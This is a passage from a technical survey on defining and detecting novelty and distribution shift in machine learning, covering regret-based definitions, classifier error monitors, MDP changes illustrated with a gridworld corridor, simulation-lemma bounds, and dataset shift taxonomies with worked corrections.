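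Boult and colleagues propose testing whether a novelty matters by measuring the regret of an agent that is optimal in the old world. However, they use *a*\* for both this agent's action and the best action in the formula, so the regret, read literally, is the loss of *a*\* minus the loss of *a*\*, which is always zero. The formula only works if the first *a*\* is the best action in the old world and the second is the best action in the new one.

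The one-step loss is a more serious problem, because the regret can be zero at the moment a push makes failure inevitable. Suppose a push sets the pole tipping so fast that nothing can save it, and it passes its 12-degree limit ten steps later. At the moment of the push, either action would have kept the pole within the limit for one more step, so the regret is 0 − 0 = 0. Just before the pole passes the limit, both actions lead to failure, so the regret is 1 − 1 = 0.

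In the standard CartPole code, every action has zero regret under this formula. Each step moves the cart and pole at their current velocities and then updates the velocities, so a push cannot affect whether the next step fails. The paper's wording, "in the next time steps", may cover a longer period, but it doesn't specify how many steps. The study's results avoid this problem because they report average reward over time, and an evaluator could also avoid it by computing regret over whole trajectories.

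Regret also leaves out harm that no action could have prevented. If the sideways force exceeds 10, it overpowers every push and the pole is bound to fall. Even the best action fails, so regret is zero and the novelty counts as managed. Performance is terrible despite the zero regret, yet Boult and colleagues treat the two measures as interchangeable when they define managed novelty. An evaluator needs to report the loss as well as the regret.

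The best action depends on the reference agent. Where no optimal agent is available, Boult and colleagues allow an arbitrary one and acknowledge that dissimilarity will depend on this choice. Regret also depends on it. For example, their look-ahead agent ignores the cart's position, so another agent that lets the cart roll off the track might have no regret relative to the look-ahead agent.

Even with a good reference agent and a longer horizon, regret can be computed only after the agent acts. It can be used to score a test, but not to decide whether a dog flap should open.

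### Rejecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Research on the safety of image classifiers has produced a related idea. A monitor that runs alongside a classifier can try to predict whether the classifier's answer is wrong, instead of whether the input is unfamiliar. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call this out-of-model-scope detection. The scope of a model *f* is the set of inputs it gets right:

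scope of *f* = all *x* for which *f*(*x*) is the correct label

A perfect monitor accepts every input in the scope and rejects the rest. Out-of-distribution detection instead rejects inputs from outside the training distribution. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) similarly proposes rejecting images on which the model's prediction does not match what a person would expect.

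In the framework's terms, such a monitor rejects high-regret inputs, whether or not they are novel. This holds only if "unknown" is an available action. Otherwise, every label for a raccoon is equally wrong, so the regret is zero. The regret is also zero when a pole will fall whatever action is taken.

To show why familiarity is a poor substitute for correctness, Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in stages. A network's accuracy fell from 94 percent on the originals to 80, 55 and then 38 percent. There is no clear stage at which the images leave the training distribution. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard four correct answers for every mistake it caught at the first stage.

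They then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using the known origin of each image. The tests used two networks and three image datasets, combined with novel classes, altered images such as blurred ones, or adversarial images. Even with novel classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in at least half of the tests, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more errors with altered and adversarial images, and it also rejected many correct answers in those tests.

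The 7 percent figure depends on the mix of images. Suppose a network makes 600 mistakes on 10,000 familiar images, and a test adds 10,000 images of new classes, all of which the network gets wrong. The perfect detector misses 600 of the 10,600 errors, or about 6 percent. If the test adds 1,000 new images instead, the detector misses 600 of 1,600 errors, or 38 percent. This strengthens the argument, since new classes are likely to be rarer in ordinary use than in a test designed around them.

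One of the networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. An exact copy of one of these images should never count as novel, so no sensible dissimilarity function would flag it. Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified images from the data used to fit one simple monitor, which raised the average share of errors it caught from 75 to 77 percent with little loss of precision.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use the same criterion and show how much it depends on the model. They compared an ordinary ResNet50 trained on ImageNet with CLIP's version of that network, which was trained on much more varied data. All the images below show classes that both networks can name.

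| Images | ResNet50 accuracy (%) | CLIP-ResNet50 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| photographs collected a decade later | 72.4 | 59.5 |
| sketches | 24.1 | 35.5 |
| pictures in other styles | 36.2 | 60.6 |
| photographs selected because classifiers got them wrong | 0.0 | 22.8 |

The two networks classify a quarter to a third of sketches correctly, so a monitor that accepts every sketch lets through mostly wrong answers, and one that rejects every sketch discards the correct ones too. The monitor may need to accept a sketch with one network and reject the same sketch with the other. A measure of how far sketches are from photographs cannot reflect this unless it takes the network into account.

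### Why one score rarely serves both purposes

Averly and Chao also compared five scores. The simplest, a network's highest softmax probability, was generally the best at catching mistakes on known classes, but no single score was best for novel classes. This is expected, since softmax probabilities measure doubt between the known classes and can be close to 1 for an input far from all of them.

A network can also be uncertain when nothing in an image is novel. Li and colleagues examined ordinary ImageNet photographs that fit several labels, such as a picture of both a dog and a ball. Networks were much less certain about these than about other familiar photographs. Confidence-based scores separated them from images of novel classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

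A designer who wants both kinds of detection therefore faces a trade-off, which *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) identifies as part of any optimal strategy for rejecting inputs. Training a network to detect novelty can even create errors. Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a set of sample outliers, which improved its detection of most novel classes but reduced its accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10 percent. In the framework's terms, the network detected novelty better but incurred more regret on changes it could otherwise have handled.

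One response is to use two scores. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an answer only if the input seems familiar enough and the network is confident enough, with a separate threshold for each. This helped when the novel images were very different from the training data, but added little when they were similar. One of their two measures uses whichever pair of thresholds works best on the test data, whereas a deployed system has to set its thresholds in advance. Part of the improvement is therefore guaranteed, because adding a second score can never lower that measure.

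### What an error-based definition requires

Guérin and colleagues consider a model's scope unambiguous, but defining that scope requires a correct label for every input. They themselves ask whether one of their brightened pictures still shows a dog. Unless someone can answer that, nobody can determine whether the picture is in scope.

A perfect monitor would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose a classifier distinguishes only dogs from frogs, and every input is one or the other. Whenever the monitor rejects the answer "dog", the correct answer must be "frog", so the classifier and monitor together never make a mistake. Real monitors can only estimate which answers are wrong.

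*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the 2022 paper, calls the model scope "purely theoretical" for this reason. It combines three monitors for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks the aircraft's position and orientation against the conditions the system is designed for. The second compares simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with the training images. The third compares the network's internal values with those from its correct detections.

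*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead defines an input as out of scope if the internal features on which the network's output relies are absent. A program can check this during a flight without knowing the correct position. But the out-of-scope inputs are no longer exactly the ones the network gets wrong, because the network may have all the relevant features and still compute the wrong position from them.

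Error-based definitions also leave out the cause of a mistake. The flap needs a new class if it mistakes a raccoon for a dog because it has no class for raccoons, but it needs a better camera if it mistakes a blurred dog for a frog. A monitor that only predicts errors would reject both pictures without distinguishing them. It would also treat all mistakes as equally bad, whereas regret can give letting a raccoon into the kitchen ten times the weight of leaving a dog outside.

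Above all, these definitions assume that every input has a correct answer. A photograph of a dog usually has one, but a single push in CartPole often doesn't, because whether the push was good depends on the pushes that follow.

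## Novelty as a change to a Markov decision process

The usual model for tasks that take a series of actions, such as CartPole, is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- a set of states
- a set of actions
- transition probabilities, P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′
- rewards, R(*s*, *a*)
- a discount factor, *g*, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay

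"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A full description also needs the probabilities of the starting states. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and its value is the reward it can expect from that state onwards:

V(*s*) = expected total of R₀ + *g*R₁ + *g*²R₂ + …

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − *g*), which is 10 when *g* is 0.9.

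In a partially observed MDP, the agent receives an observation instead of the state. The state determines the probability of each observation, and the agent may need memory to act well. The framework's perceptual operator is the special case in which each state always produces the same observation.

Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, treat novelty as a transformation of an MDP *M* into another, *M*′. The regret of an agent that keeps its old policy is then the value of the best policy minus the value of the old one, both measured in *M*′. This measure avoids the problem with one-step losses, because a push that makes failure inevitable lowers the value as soon as the agent makes it.

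### Seven changes to one corridor

NovGrid is a set of gridworlds, toy environments made of squares, with doors, keys and lava. A smaller gridworld is enough here, a corridor of five squares numbered from left to right. A robot starts on square 3 and can move left or right. Square 4 has a locked door, and the key is on square 1, where the robot picks it up automatically. Reaching square 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run.

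The robot's policy is to go left when it doesn't have the key and right when it does. The robot reaches square 5 on its sixth move, so with *g* at 0.9 the policy's value is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and no policy does better. The table lists changes made one at a time, with values from the starting square.

| Part that changes | Change | Old policy | Best policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transitions | the door is unlocked | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
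| transitions | every move fails half the time | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| rewards | pressing left on square 1 pays 0.1 each time | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| observations | the key sensor always reads "no key" | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| starting state | the robot starts in the doorway without the key | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| states and actions | a new "jump" action crosses two squares | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| other agents | a second robot opens the door after one push | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.22 |

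In four of the seven cases, the old policy gets the same reward as before, although a better policy now exists. An evaluator who looks for a drop in reward would miss all four. Balloch and colleagues point out that an agent that does not explore may keep fetching a key it no longer needs. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) describes a case where lava became safe to walk on, which opened a shorter route to the goal. Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its world and trains inside that model, never found the shortcut.

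NovGrid calls a novelty a shortcut if the best solutions become shorter, a barrier if they become longer, and a delta if they stay the same length. These categories describe the change to the task, not the effect on the agent. The broken sensor leaves the best solution at six moves, so it counts as a delta, yet it causes the largest regret in the table because the robot reaches square 1, reads "no key" and presses left forever. A robot that remembered visiting square 1 would incur no regret.

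Changing the starting state does harm for a different reason. A policy that was optimal in every state would still be optimal if only the starting state changed. The robot's rule was optimal on the way from square 3, but in the doorway it sends the robot back for a key it doesn't need.

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) list five parts that can change: the transitions, the rewards, the observations, the starting states and the policy's implementation, meaning whatever turns a chosen action into an executed one. In the corridor, moves might fail because the floor is wet, which is a change in transitions, or because a motor drops commands, which is a change in implementation. The robot could collect identical data in both cases, and Wibowo and colleagues leave identifying an unknown source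 to future research. They also compared three learning algorithms in gridworlds and found that the ranking depended on which part had changed, so anyone who calls an algorithm robust needs to specify the part.

The transitions can include the behavior of other agents. As long as the state records whether a push has happened, the second robot's behavior can be represented to the first as a transition in which the door opens after a push. If the second robot changes its strategy, the transitions change.

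Whether there are two processes or one depends on what the state includes. If it includes whether the door is locked, an unlocked door is another state of one larger process. The framework needs this larger description because its definitions compare states, and the robot's possible positions are the same five squares whether or not the door is locked. CartPole's world state includes gravity for the same reason.

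Balloch divides an MDP into a domain (states, actions and transitions) and a task (rewards and optimal policies), and argues that this extends the framework because it can also model changes to the reward. But the framework can already represent such a change in CartPole, where the world state includes the angle at which the pole counts as fallen, so a stricter limit changes the loss. The dissertation also uses "nuisance novelty" for changes that don't affect the optimal policy, such as the failing moves, whereas these changes count as managed in the framework.

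### A bound on the cost of a small change

If the transition probabilities change only a little, the old policy cannot lose much reward. Let *e* be the largest total variation between the old and new transition probabilities, over all states and actions. Total variation is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the only change is that a move that always worked now fails 1 percent of the time, *e* is 0.01. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and do not change.

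Take any fixed policy, and let Δ be the largest difference between its old and new values in any state. A state's value is the immediate reward plus *g* times the expected value of the next state. The immediate rewards are equal, so only two things can contribute to the difference:

1. The robot may end up in a different next state. At most *e* of the probability has moved, and the values of two states differ by at most 1/(1 − *g*), so this contributes at most *ge*/(1 − *g*).
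2. The same next state may have a different value in the new process. This contributes at most *g*Δ.

Therefore Δ ≤ *ge*/(1 − *g*) + *g*Δ, and solving for Δ gives

Δ ≤ *ge* / (1 − *g*)²

This is the simulation lemma for unchanged rewards. Regret compares two policies, so it takes one more step. Going from the new process to the old one lowers the value of the new best policy by at most Δ. In the old process, the old best policy is at least as good. Going back to the new process lowers the old policy's value by at most Δ again. So

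regret ≤ 2*ge* / (1 − *g*)²

When *g* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.01, the bound is 1.8 out of a possible 10. The total reward in the corridor never exceeds 1, so values there differ by at most 1 instead of 10, and the same derivation gives a bound of 0.18.

This gives the framework a reason it lacked for choosing a particular threshold. Suppose an evaluator uses *e* as the dissimilarity between two processes and will tolerate a regret of 0.5 out of 10. If the agent's old policy was optimal, any change with *e* below about 0.0028 is certain to stay within that tolerance. But this threshold is very strict. An evaluator using it would flag a corridor in which one move in three hundred fails, and a robot would need hundreds of moves to notice the change.

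The bound also deteriorates quickly as *g* approaches 1. With *g* at 0.99 and *e* still at 0.01, it is 198, although no value can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the recursion, which allows another *e* of probability to go astray at every step until more than all of it has. They track the probability that the two processes still agree, which shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − *e* per step, and obtain

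Δ ≤ 1/(1 − *g*) − 1/(1 − *g*(1 − *e*))

This lowers the bound on regret from 1.8 to 1.65 when *g* is 0.9, and from 198 to 99.5 when *g* is 0.99. With a bound of 99.5, an agent could still lose almost all of the possible return.

Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to prove that their bound on Δ is as tight as possible. In the original process, the first state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the second gives no reward. In the new process, the first state leads to the second with probability *e*. The example concerns the value of a single policy, and the regret is zero because the choice of action makes no difference.

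### Why a large change need not cost anything

The converse of the bound fails, so a large *e* is no evidence that a change is harmful, even though a small *e* can show that it is safe. When every move in the corridor fails half the time, *e* is 0.5 and the bound is 90, which is too large to be useful, but the actual regret is zero. The robot takes longer, but it still has to fetch the key and carry it to the door. The stronger pushes in CartPole were harmless in the same way.

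Part of the problem is that *e* is a maximum over all states and actions, including those that never matter. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the lemma with an average over the states and actions that the policy visits, which makes the constant larger. In the unlocked corridor, this average is zero for the old policy because the robot never pushes the door without the key. The lemma then correctly implies that the old policy's value cannot change. Its regret is still 0.31, however, because the best new policy does push the door without the key. An agent's own experience may therefore contain no evidence of a novelty that it should exploit.

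Rewards can also change greatly without causing any regret. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, ran tournaments between 30 fixed strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, under the usual payoffs and under twenty altered sets. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 6 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. Multiplying all payoffs by 100 left every score unchanged, as expected, because it multiplies every policy's value by the same number.

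In another altered set of payoffs, both players get 60 if they make the same choice and 20,000 if they make different ones. All strategies then scored 0.5, because the score measures only how a player does relative to the opponent, and here both always earn the same. Kejriwal and colleagues conclude that the choice of strategy has become irrelevant to the payoff, but two players who differ earn over three hundred times as much as two who match. The prisoner's dilemma is not a zero-sum game, and scoring it as one hides any gain or loss that both players share.

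Across the twenty changes, 27 of the 30 strategies had an average score that differed from their baseline at the 99 percent confidence level. Kejriwal and colleagues chose the changes by hand, so the result applies only to those changes. In poker, where they tested ten strategies under five new rules, the most "robust" player chose its actions at random. This is partly because they measured robustness by the average score after the novelty, not by the change in score. Neither the score nor the change measures regret, since the study does not compute how well the best reply to each opponent would have done.

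### Theories that describe the environment

An MDP shows which parts of an environment can change but doesn't list the possible changes. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, argued that a theory of novelty should include such a list. The paper describes an environment by its setting in space and time, the structures in it, the processes that alter them, and constraints on what can happen. It treats novelties as transformations of these four elements. In the corridor, a sixth square would change the setting, a second kind of key would change the structures, a wet floor would change the processes, and a rule that the door opens only at night would change the constraints.

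Langley explicitly did not propose a formalism, but the scheme suggests hypotheses that experiments could test. One is that agents recover more easily from changes to structures than from changes to processes. Another is that a global change, such as thicker water around an underwater vehicle, does more damage than a local one but is quicker to learn, because every movement provides data about it. Langley's statement of the learning problem covers only changes that degrade performance, so an agent could solve it perfectly without ever discovering the unlocked door.

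*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) provides the missing formalism. Its language, T-SAL, extends a family of languages for specifying planning problems. T-SAL describes an environment in two parts. The domain contains the dynamics, including the object types, the actions with their preconditions and effects, and the events and processes that no agent chooses. The scenario generator contains the probabilities of the starting states and a function that scores each agent's performance.

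R-transformations change the domain, and T-transformations change the scenario generator. The letters come from a theory of creativity and are confusing here, because R-transformations include changes to transitions, and T-transformations include changes to rewards. There are 30 R-transformations, such as adding an action or removing a precondition. (The paper counts five T-transformations but names six.) Each one turns an environment into another environment, so an evaluator can chain them into sequences of any length:

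apply(transformation, domain, scenario generator) = (new domain, new scenario generator)

An evaluator unlocks the corridor's door by removing "has the key" from the preconditions for moving onto square 4, which is an R-transformation. Starting the robot in the doorway is a T-transformation. The broken sensor doesn't clearly fit either type, because neither part of the description is reserved for what an agent observes.

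The same novelty can be described in several ways. If the domain has a variable for the state of the lock, the evaluator could leave the preconditions unchanged and start every run with the lock open. The robot could then make the same moves, but the novelty would be a T-transformation. Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge this "wiggle room" and note that their earlier formalism, based on partially observed MDPs, had much less of it. As with units and vocabularies, the category depends partly on how someone described the environment.

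Clary starts from a causal model, which represents the variables of the environment and what affects what. A novelty is an intervention that replaces one or more values in this model. This definition is attractive because an intervention leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If someone opens the lock, everything the robot has learned about moving between squares 1, 2 and 3 should still hold, and Clary wants to establish when such estimates carry over. This was a plan for a doctoral thesis, with proofs only in outline, so it does not yet offer a rival theory.

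### Comparing agents on the same novelty

Molineaux and colleagues object to definitions of novelty that depend on an agent's experience. They argue that two agents then cannot truly be compared on the same novelty unless their past experiences are identical. If one robot has trained only with locked doors and another with both locked and unlocked ones, an unlocked door is novel to the first and familiar to the second, so under the framework they have not taken the same test. In T-SAL they have, because novelty is the difference between two environments, regardless of which agents have experienced them.

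The objection is right about test design, since an evaluator must be able to give every agent the same change. But comparing agents without considering their experience can mislead. If the second robot walks straight through the door, T-SAL alone can't show whether it adapted or remembered. T-SAL also counts the change from unlocked to locked as a novelty, even for an agent that has gone back and forth between the two all its life. An evaluator can apply the same transformation to every agent and separately record what each has experienced.

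Some definitions depend even more on the agent than the framework's does. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) defines novelty by the objects, states and actions that an agent does not know about, and assumes that the agent's plan fails as a result. The unlocked door would not count as a novelty, because the old plan still works.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Each novelty changes the computer but keeps the instruction and the grading the same. For example, a folder that the model would normally write to becomes read-only. A pipeline built on GPT-5.5 finds an assumption behind a successful run and breaks it. It keeps the changed task only if the original reference solution now fails and an adapted one succeeds. This is a practical compromise, because the novelty is relative to one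 reference strategy but all seven models in the study face the same pairs of tasks.

| Model | Original tasks solved (%) | Changed tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 |

These are five of the models, on the largest of three test sets. GPT-5.4-mini did better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks and much worse on the changed ones, which is the sort of comparison that Molineaux and colleagues wanted. The drawback is that a change may not affect a model whose strategy never relied on the broken assumption. Singh and colleagues make this point about novelty themselves. A model can therefore do well because it adapted or because it never worked like GPT-5.5. Requiring the original solution to fail also excludes every shortcut.

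### Which theories describe a closed world

Boult and Scheirer, who defend the framework, use their argument about closed worlds to object to theories such as Langley's. These theories generate novelties through an enumerable set of transformations, but an open world is supposed to contain things that nobody has defined.

T-SAL can generate infinitely many environments, and one of its effects can create an unlimited number of new objects during a run. This does not answer the objection, because an infinite set can still be closed. For example, starting from 1 and repeatedly adding 1 produces infinitely many numbers but never one half.

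But "enumerable" is a weaker restriction than it seems. A list can't contain every possible strength of gravity, because there are more real numbers than list entries, but it can contain every fraction, and there are fractions arbitrarily close to any real number. Since the framework ignores differences below a threshold, such a list could come close enough to every strength of gravity for the framework's purposes.

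The more serious limit is vocabulary. The drinks robot's evaluator recorded only colour and volume, and no change to those variables turns water into acid. One of T-SAL's transformations adds new variables, but someone still has to think of chemical composition, or a program has to generate it by chance and connect it correctly to the dynamics. The objection that no generator can guarantee full coverage is therefore correct, but it is a weak reason to reject generators, because any actual test consists of a finite number of cases that somebody or something produced.

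The framework has the same limit, because every allowed world state is a list of values for the same quantities. It also permits a world space with finitely many items, which is a closed world by Boult and Scheirer's own standard. The framework allows the transition function to be wrong, but its definition of world novelty compares states, and even an unforeseen next state has to be a list of values for those quantities.

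Suppose the corridor's world state records the robot's square, the key and the lock, and the floor becomes so wet that half of all moves fail. The transition function is now wrong, but the squares, the key and the lock are all still familiar, so no state is a world novelty. The evaluator could add the floor's grip to the world state, or measure dissimilarity between sequences of states, which would reveal the failed moves. Either fix changes the theory, so unless the evaluator makes it before the floor gets wet, the change can only be judged novel after the fact.

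Boult and Scheirer's theories have the advantage of applying to cases that no generator produced, such as a real raccoon at a real flap, as long as the world state has variables for them. Boult and Scheirer also accept that a generative model can be consistent with their definitions. An evaluator could use T-SAL to produce the unlocked door and a dissimilarity function to decide whether it is novel to a particular robot, provided that both descriptions include the lock.

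## Novelty theories and dataset shift taxonomies compared

For a classifier, the usual way to describe a changed environment is dataset shift, a difference between the probability distributions of the training data and the test data. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, set out the classic taxonomy. Let *x* be an image and *y* its label. The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of each combination of the two, and it factorizes in two ways:

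P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*)

The types of shift differ in which factor changes:

- Covariate shift: P(*x*) changes and P(*y* | *x*) stays the same.
- Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift: P(*y*) changes and P(*x* | *y*) stays the same.
- Concept shift: P(*y* | *x*) changes and P(*x*) stays the same, or P(*x* | *y*) changes and P(*y*) stays the same.

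The choice of factorization depends on whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. In fraud detection, a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so the first factorization applies. In medical diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so the second applies. Under the classic definitions, covariate shift can occur only in the first kind of problem and label shift only in the second. A shift in both factors at once has no name of its own, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered such cases impossible to solve at the time.

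When a new class arrives, P(*y*) rises from zero for some label. This resembles an extreme label shift, but label shift assumes that P(*x* | *y*) stays the same between training and testing, and the training data contain no images of the new class to define that distribution. The classic taxonomy assumes a fixed list of classes and has no category for this case.

### Four changes to one classifier

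Suppose a camera in a park photographs animals, and a classifier has trained on equal numbers of dogs and wolves. Consider four separate changes:

1. Dogs become more common and make up 80 percent of the animals.
2. Snow falls, and no training photograph had snow in the background.
3. A fox arrives.
4. The park starts to count wolfdogs as wolves. They are 30 percent of all the animals, and their label used to be "dog".

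*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) offers a test for the direction of causation between an image and its label. The image causes the label if editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. By this test, the park's photographs cause their labels if staff identify the animals by looking at the photographs, but not if they test the animals' DNA.

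| Change | Labels from DNA tests | Labels from looking at photographs |
|---|---|---|
| more dogs | label shift | covariate shift |
| snow | concept shift | covariate shift |
| fox | no entry | no entry |
| wolfdogs relabelled | both factors change | concept shift |

The same snow on the same animals can be a concept shift or a covariate shift, depending on how the park got its labels. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses a third term, conditional shift, for any change in P(*x* | *y*).

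With DNA tests, the relabelling falls into the category that Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered impossible to solve, because both the share of animals labelled "dog" and the typical photograph of a "dog" change. The share drops from 50 to 20 percent. Castro and colleagues call such a change annotation shift, and they also see no clear solution without assumptions about its cause, except to label some of the data again. In practice the park can do this in an afternoon by relabelling its training photographs, as long as someone passes on the new rule.

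### Semantic and covariate shift

Research on detecting unfamiliar images mostly uses a simpler division. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish covariate shift, in which known classes look different, from semantic shift, in which new classes appear. The division reflects the idea that a classifier should still recognize a dog in the snow but should reject a fox if foxes are a new class. Yang and colleagues make exceptions for some high-risk tasks, such as classifying medical images, where a system may have to reject anything unlike its training data.

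*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so a fox in the snow has both. Whether the fox belongs to a new class also depends on the label set. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) gives the example of a tiger that a system has never seen but can add to its existing class "animal". If the park's classes were "mammal" and "bird", the fox would be an unfamiliar member of a known class, and the classifier should try to label it "mammal".

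Yang and colleagues express semantic shift as a difference in P(*y*) between training and test data. This formula is too broad because it also covers a larger share of dogs in the test data, where no image needs to be rejected. They avoid this problem in the text by requiring that the new images share no labels with the training data. They also state that a shift in P(*y*) naturally leads to a shift in P(*x*), but relabelling the wolfdogs changes P(*y*) without changing P(*x*).

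More recent works differ on which kind of shift a new class, such as the fox, represents. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept/semantic shift" for new classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) counts a new class as a label shift, which it treats as a kind of semantic shift. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) puts new classes under covariate shift and adds that the distribution of labels stays the same, which cannot be true if a new class has appeared.

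Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote their paper to end this sort of confusion, but their conclusion defines prior probability shift with P(*y* | *x*) held constant, which contradicts their earlier definition. Anyone who uses these terms needs to state which factor changes.

### The four changes in the framework

To apply Boult and Scheirer's framework, we choose a world state that contains the animal, the background, the proportions of dogs and wolves in the park, and the labelling rule. We define D_world to measure differences in species, proportions and labelling rule, but not in background. D_obs compares single photographs, and the agent flags any photograph that looks unlike all its training images.

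| Change | World novelty | Observation novelty | Agent novelty | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more dogs | yes | no | no | imperceptible and ignored |
| snow | no | yes | yes | faux |
| fox, unfamiliar features | yes | yes | yes | unanimous |
| fox, a dog's features | yes | no | no | imperceptible and ignored |
| wolfdogs relabelled | yes | no | no | imperceptible and ignored |

The first row assumes that the world state includes the proportions, which Boult and Scheirer allow. Without them, the nearest-experience rule finds a close match for every dog and detects no novelty, however many dogs arrive.

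The change is imperceptible only because D_obs compares one photograph at a time. Before the change, a batch of 50 photographs had about 25 of dogs on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. A batch with 40 is more than four standard deviations above that average, so an evaluator who treats each batch as one observation can class the change as an observation novelty.

Snow counts as faux novelty here because this evaluator's D_world covers only species, proportions and the labelling rule. If it also covered the background, the snow would be a unanimous novelty. Existing detectors meant to find new classes often react to such changes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that the leading methods relied so heavily on covariate shift that they could easily mistake altered images of known classes for unknown ones. A classifier that rejects every dog in the snow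 is less useful, whereas a monitor that tries to predict errors would accept the dogs that the classifier still labels correctly.

Relabelling changes neither the photographs nor the animals, so comparing images can't reveal it. But the labelling rule determines which answers are correct, so it is relevant to the task and belongs in the world state. An evaluator who describes the world only by what is in front of the camera would find no novelty, even though the classifier gets every wolfdog wrong.

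### Corrections for a known type of shift

If we know which factor changed and which stayed the same, we can often correct for the change. Take a blurry photograph that was 40 percent likely to show a dog and 60 percent likely to show a wolf when the two were equally common. Under label shift, each probability is multiplied by the new share of its class divided by the old one:

dog: 0.4 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.64

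wolf: 0.6 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.24

These become 0.73 and 0.27 when scaled to sum to one. The best answer has changed from "wolf" to "dog" although the photograph is the same. The framework can represent the harm as regret, but it has no rule for computing the new answer.

The new shares can be estimated without any new labels. Suppose the classifier labels 90 percent of dogs and 20 percent of wolves as "dog", and 76 percent of the new photographs get that label. If *p* is the new share of dogs, then

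0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.76

and *p* is 0.8.

This works only if the shift is in fact label shift. Suppose the share of dogs is still one half, but snow makes the classifier label 62 percent of wolves as "dog". The total share labeled "dog" is again 76 percent, but the estimate of 0.8 is now far too high. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* notes that several assumptions can fit the same observations and call for different responses. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes the same difficulty in hospitals, where a new scanner and a change in how common a disease is can affect a model's outputs in similar ways. Corrections for one tend to fail on the other, so the paper proposes a method for identifying the type of shift first.

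A common correction for covariate shift weights each training image by P_test(*x*)/P_train(*x*). If one in ten training photographs had snow and six in ten new ones do, each snowy training photograph gets a weight of six. In the park, however, no training photograph had snow, so the denominator is zero and there are no snowy examples to reweight.

In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) states the assumption behind such weights, that anything with zero probability in training must also have zero probability in the test. Tasche studies combinations of label shift and covariate shift in which the weight is a function of the image times a function of the label. Such a combination could describe a winter with more dogs and more snow, if the training data had included some snow. The fox violates the assumption. Tasche calls the assumption rather strong and notes that much research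 does without it.

The assumption also means that weighting fails for the unfamiliar images that the nearest-experience rule detects, because with plenty of training data, an image far from every training image lies in a region where P_train(*x*) is close to zero. Weighting does work when familiar images appear in new proportions, a change the rule misses.

### Estimating the share of a class nobody has labelled

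Ordinary corrections for label shift fail when a new class arrives. Suppose half the animals are now dogs, a quarter are wolves and a quarter are foxes, and the classifier labels every fox as "dog". It then labels 75 percent of the photographs "dog", and the equation above gives 79 percent as the share of dogs, when the true share is 50 percent.

In *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) showed that this problem can still have a solution. They allow the shares of the known classes to change and one new class to appear, but assume that the known classes look the same as before. The shares can be recovered if, for example, each known class produces some images that no other class, including the new one, produces.

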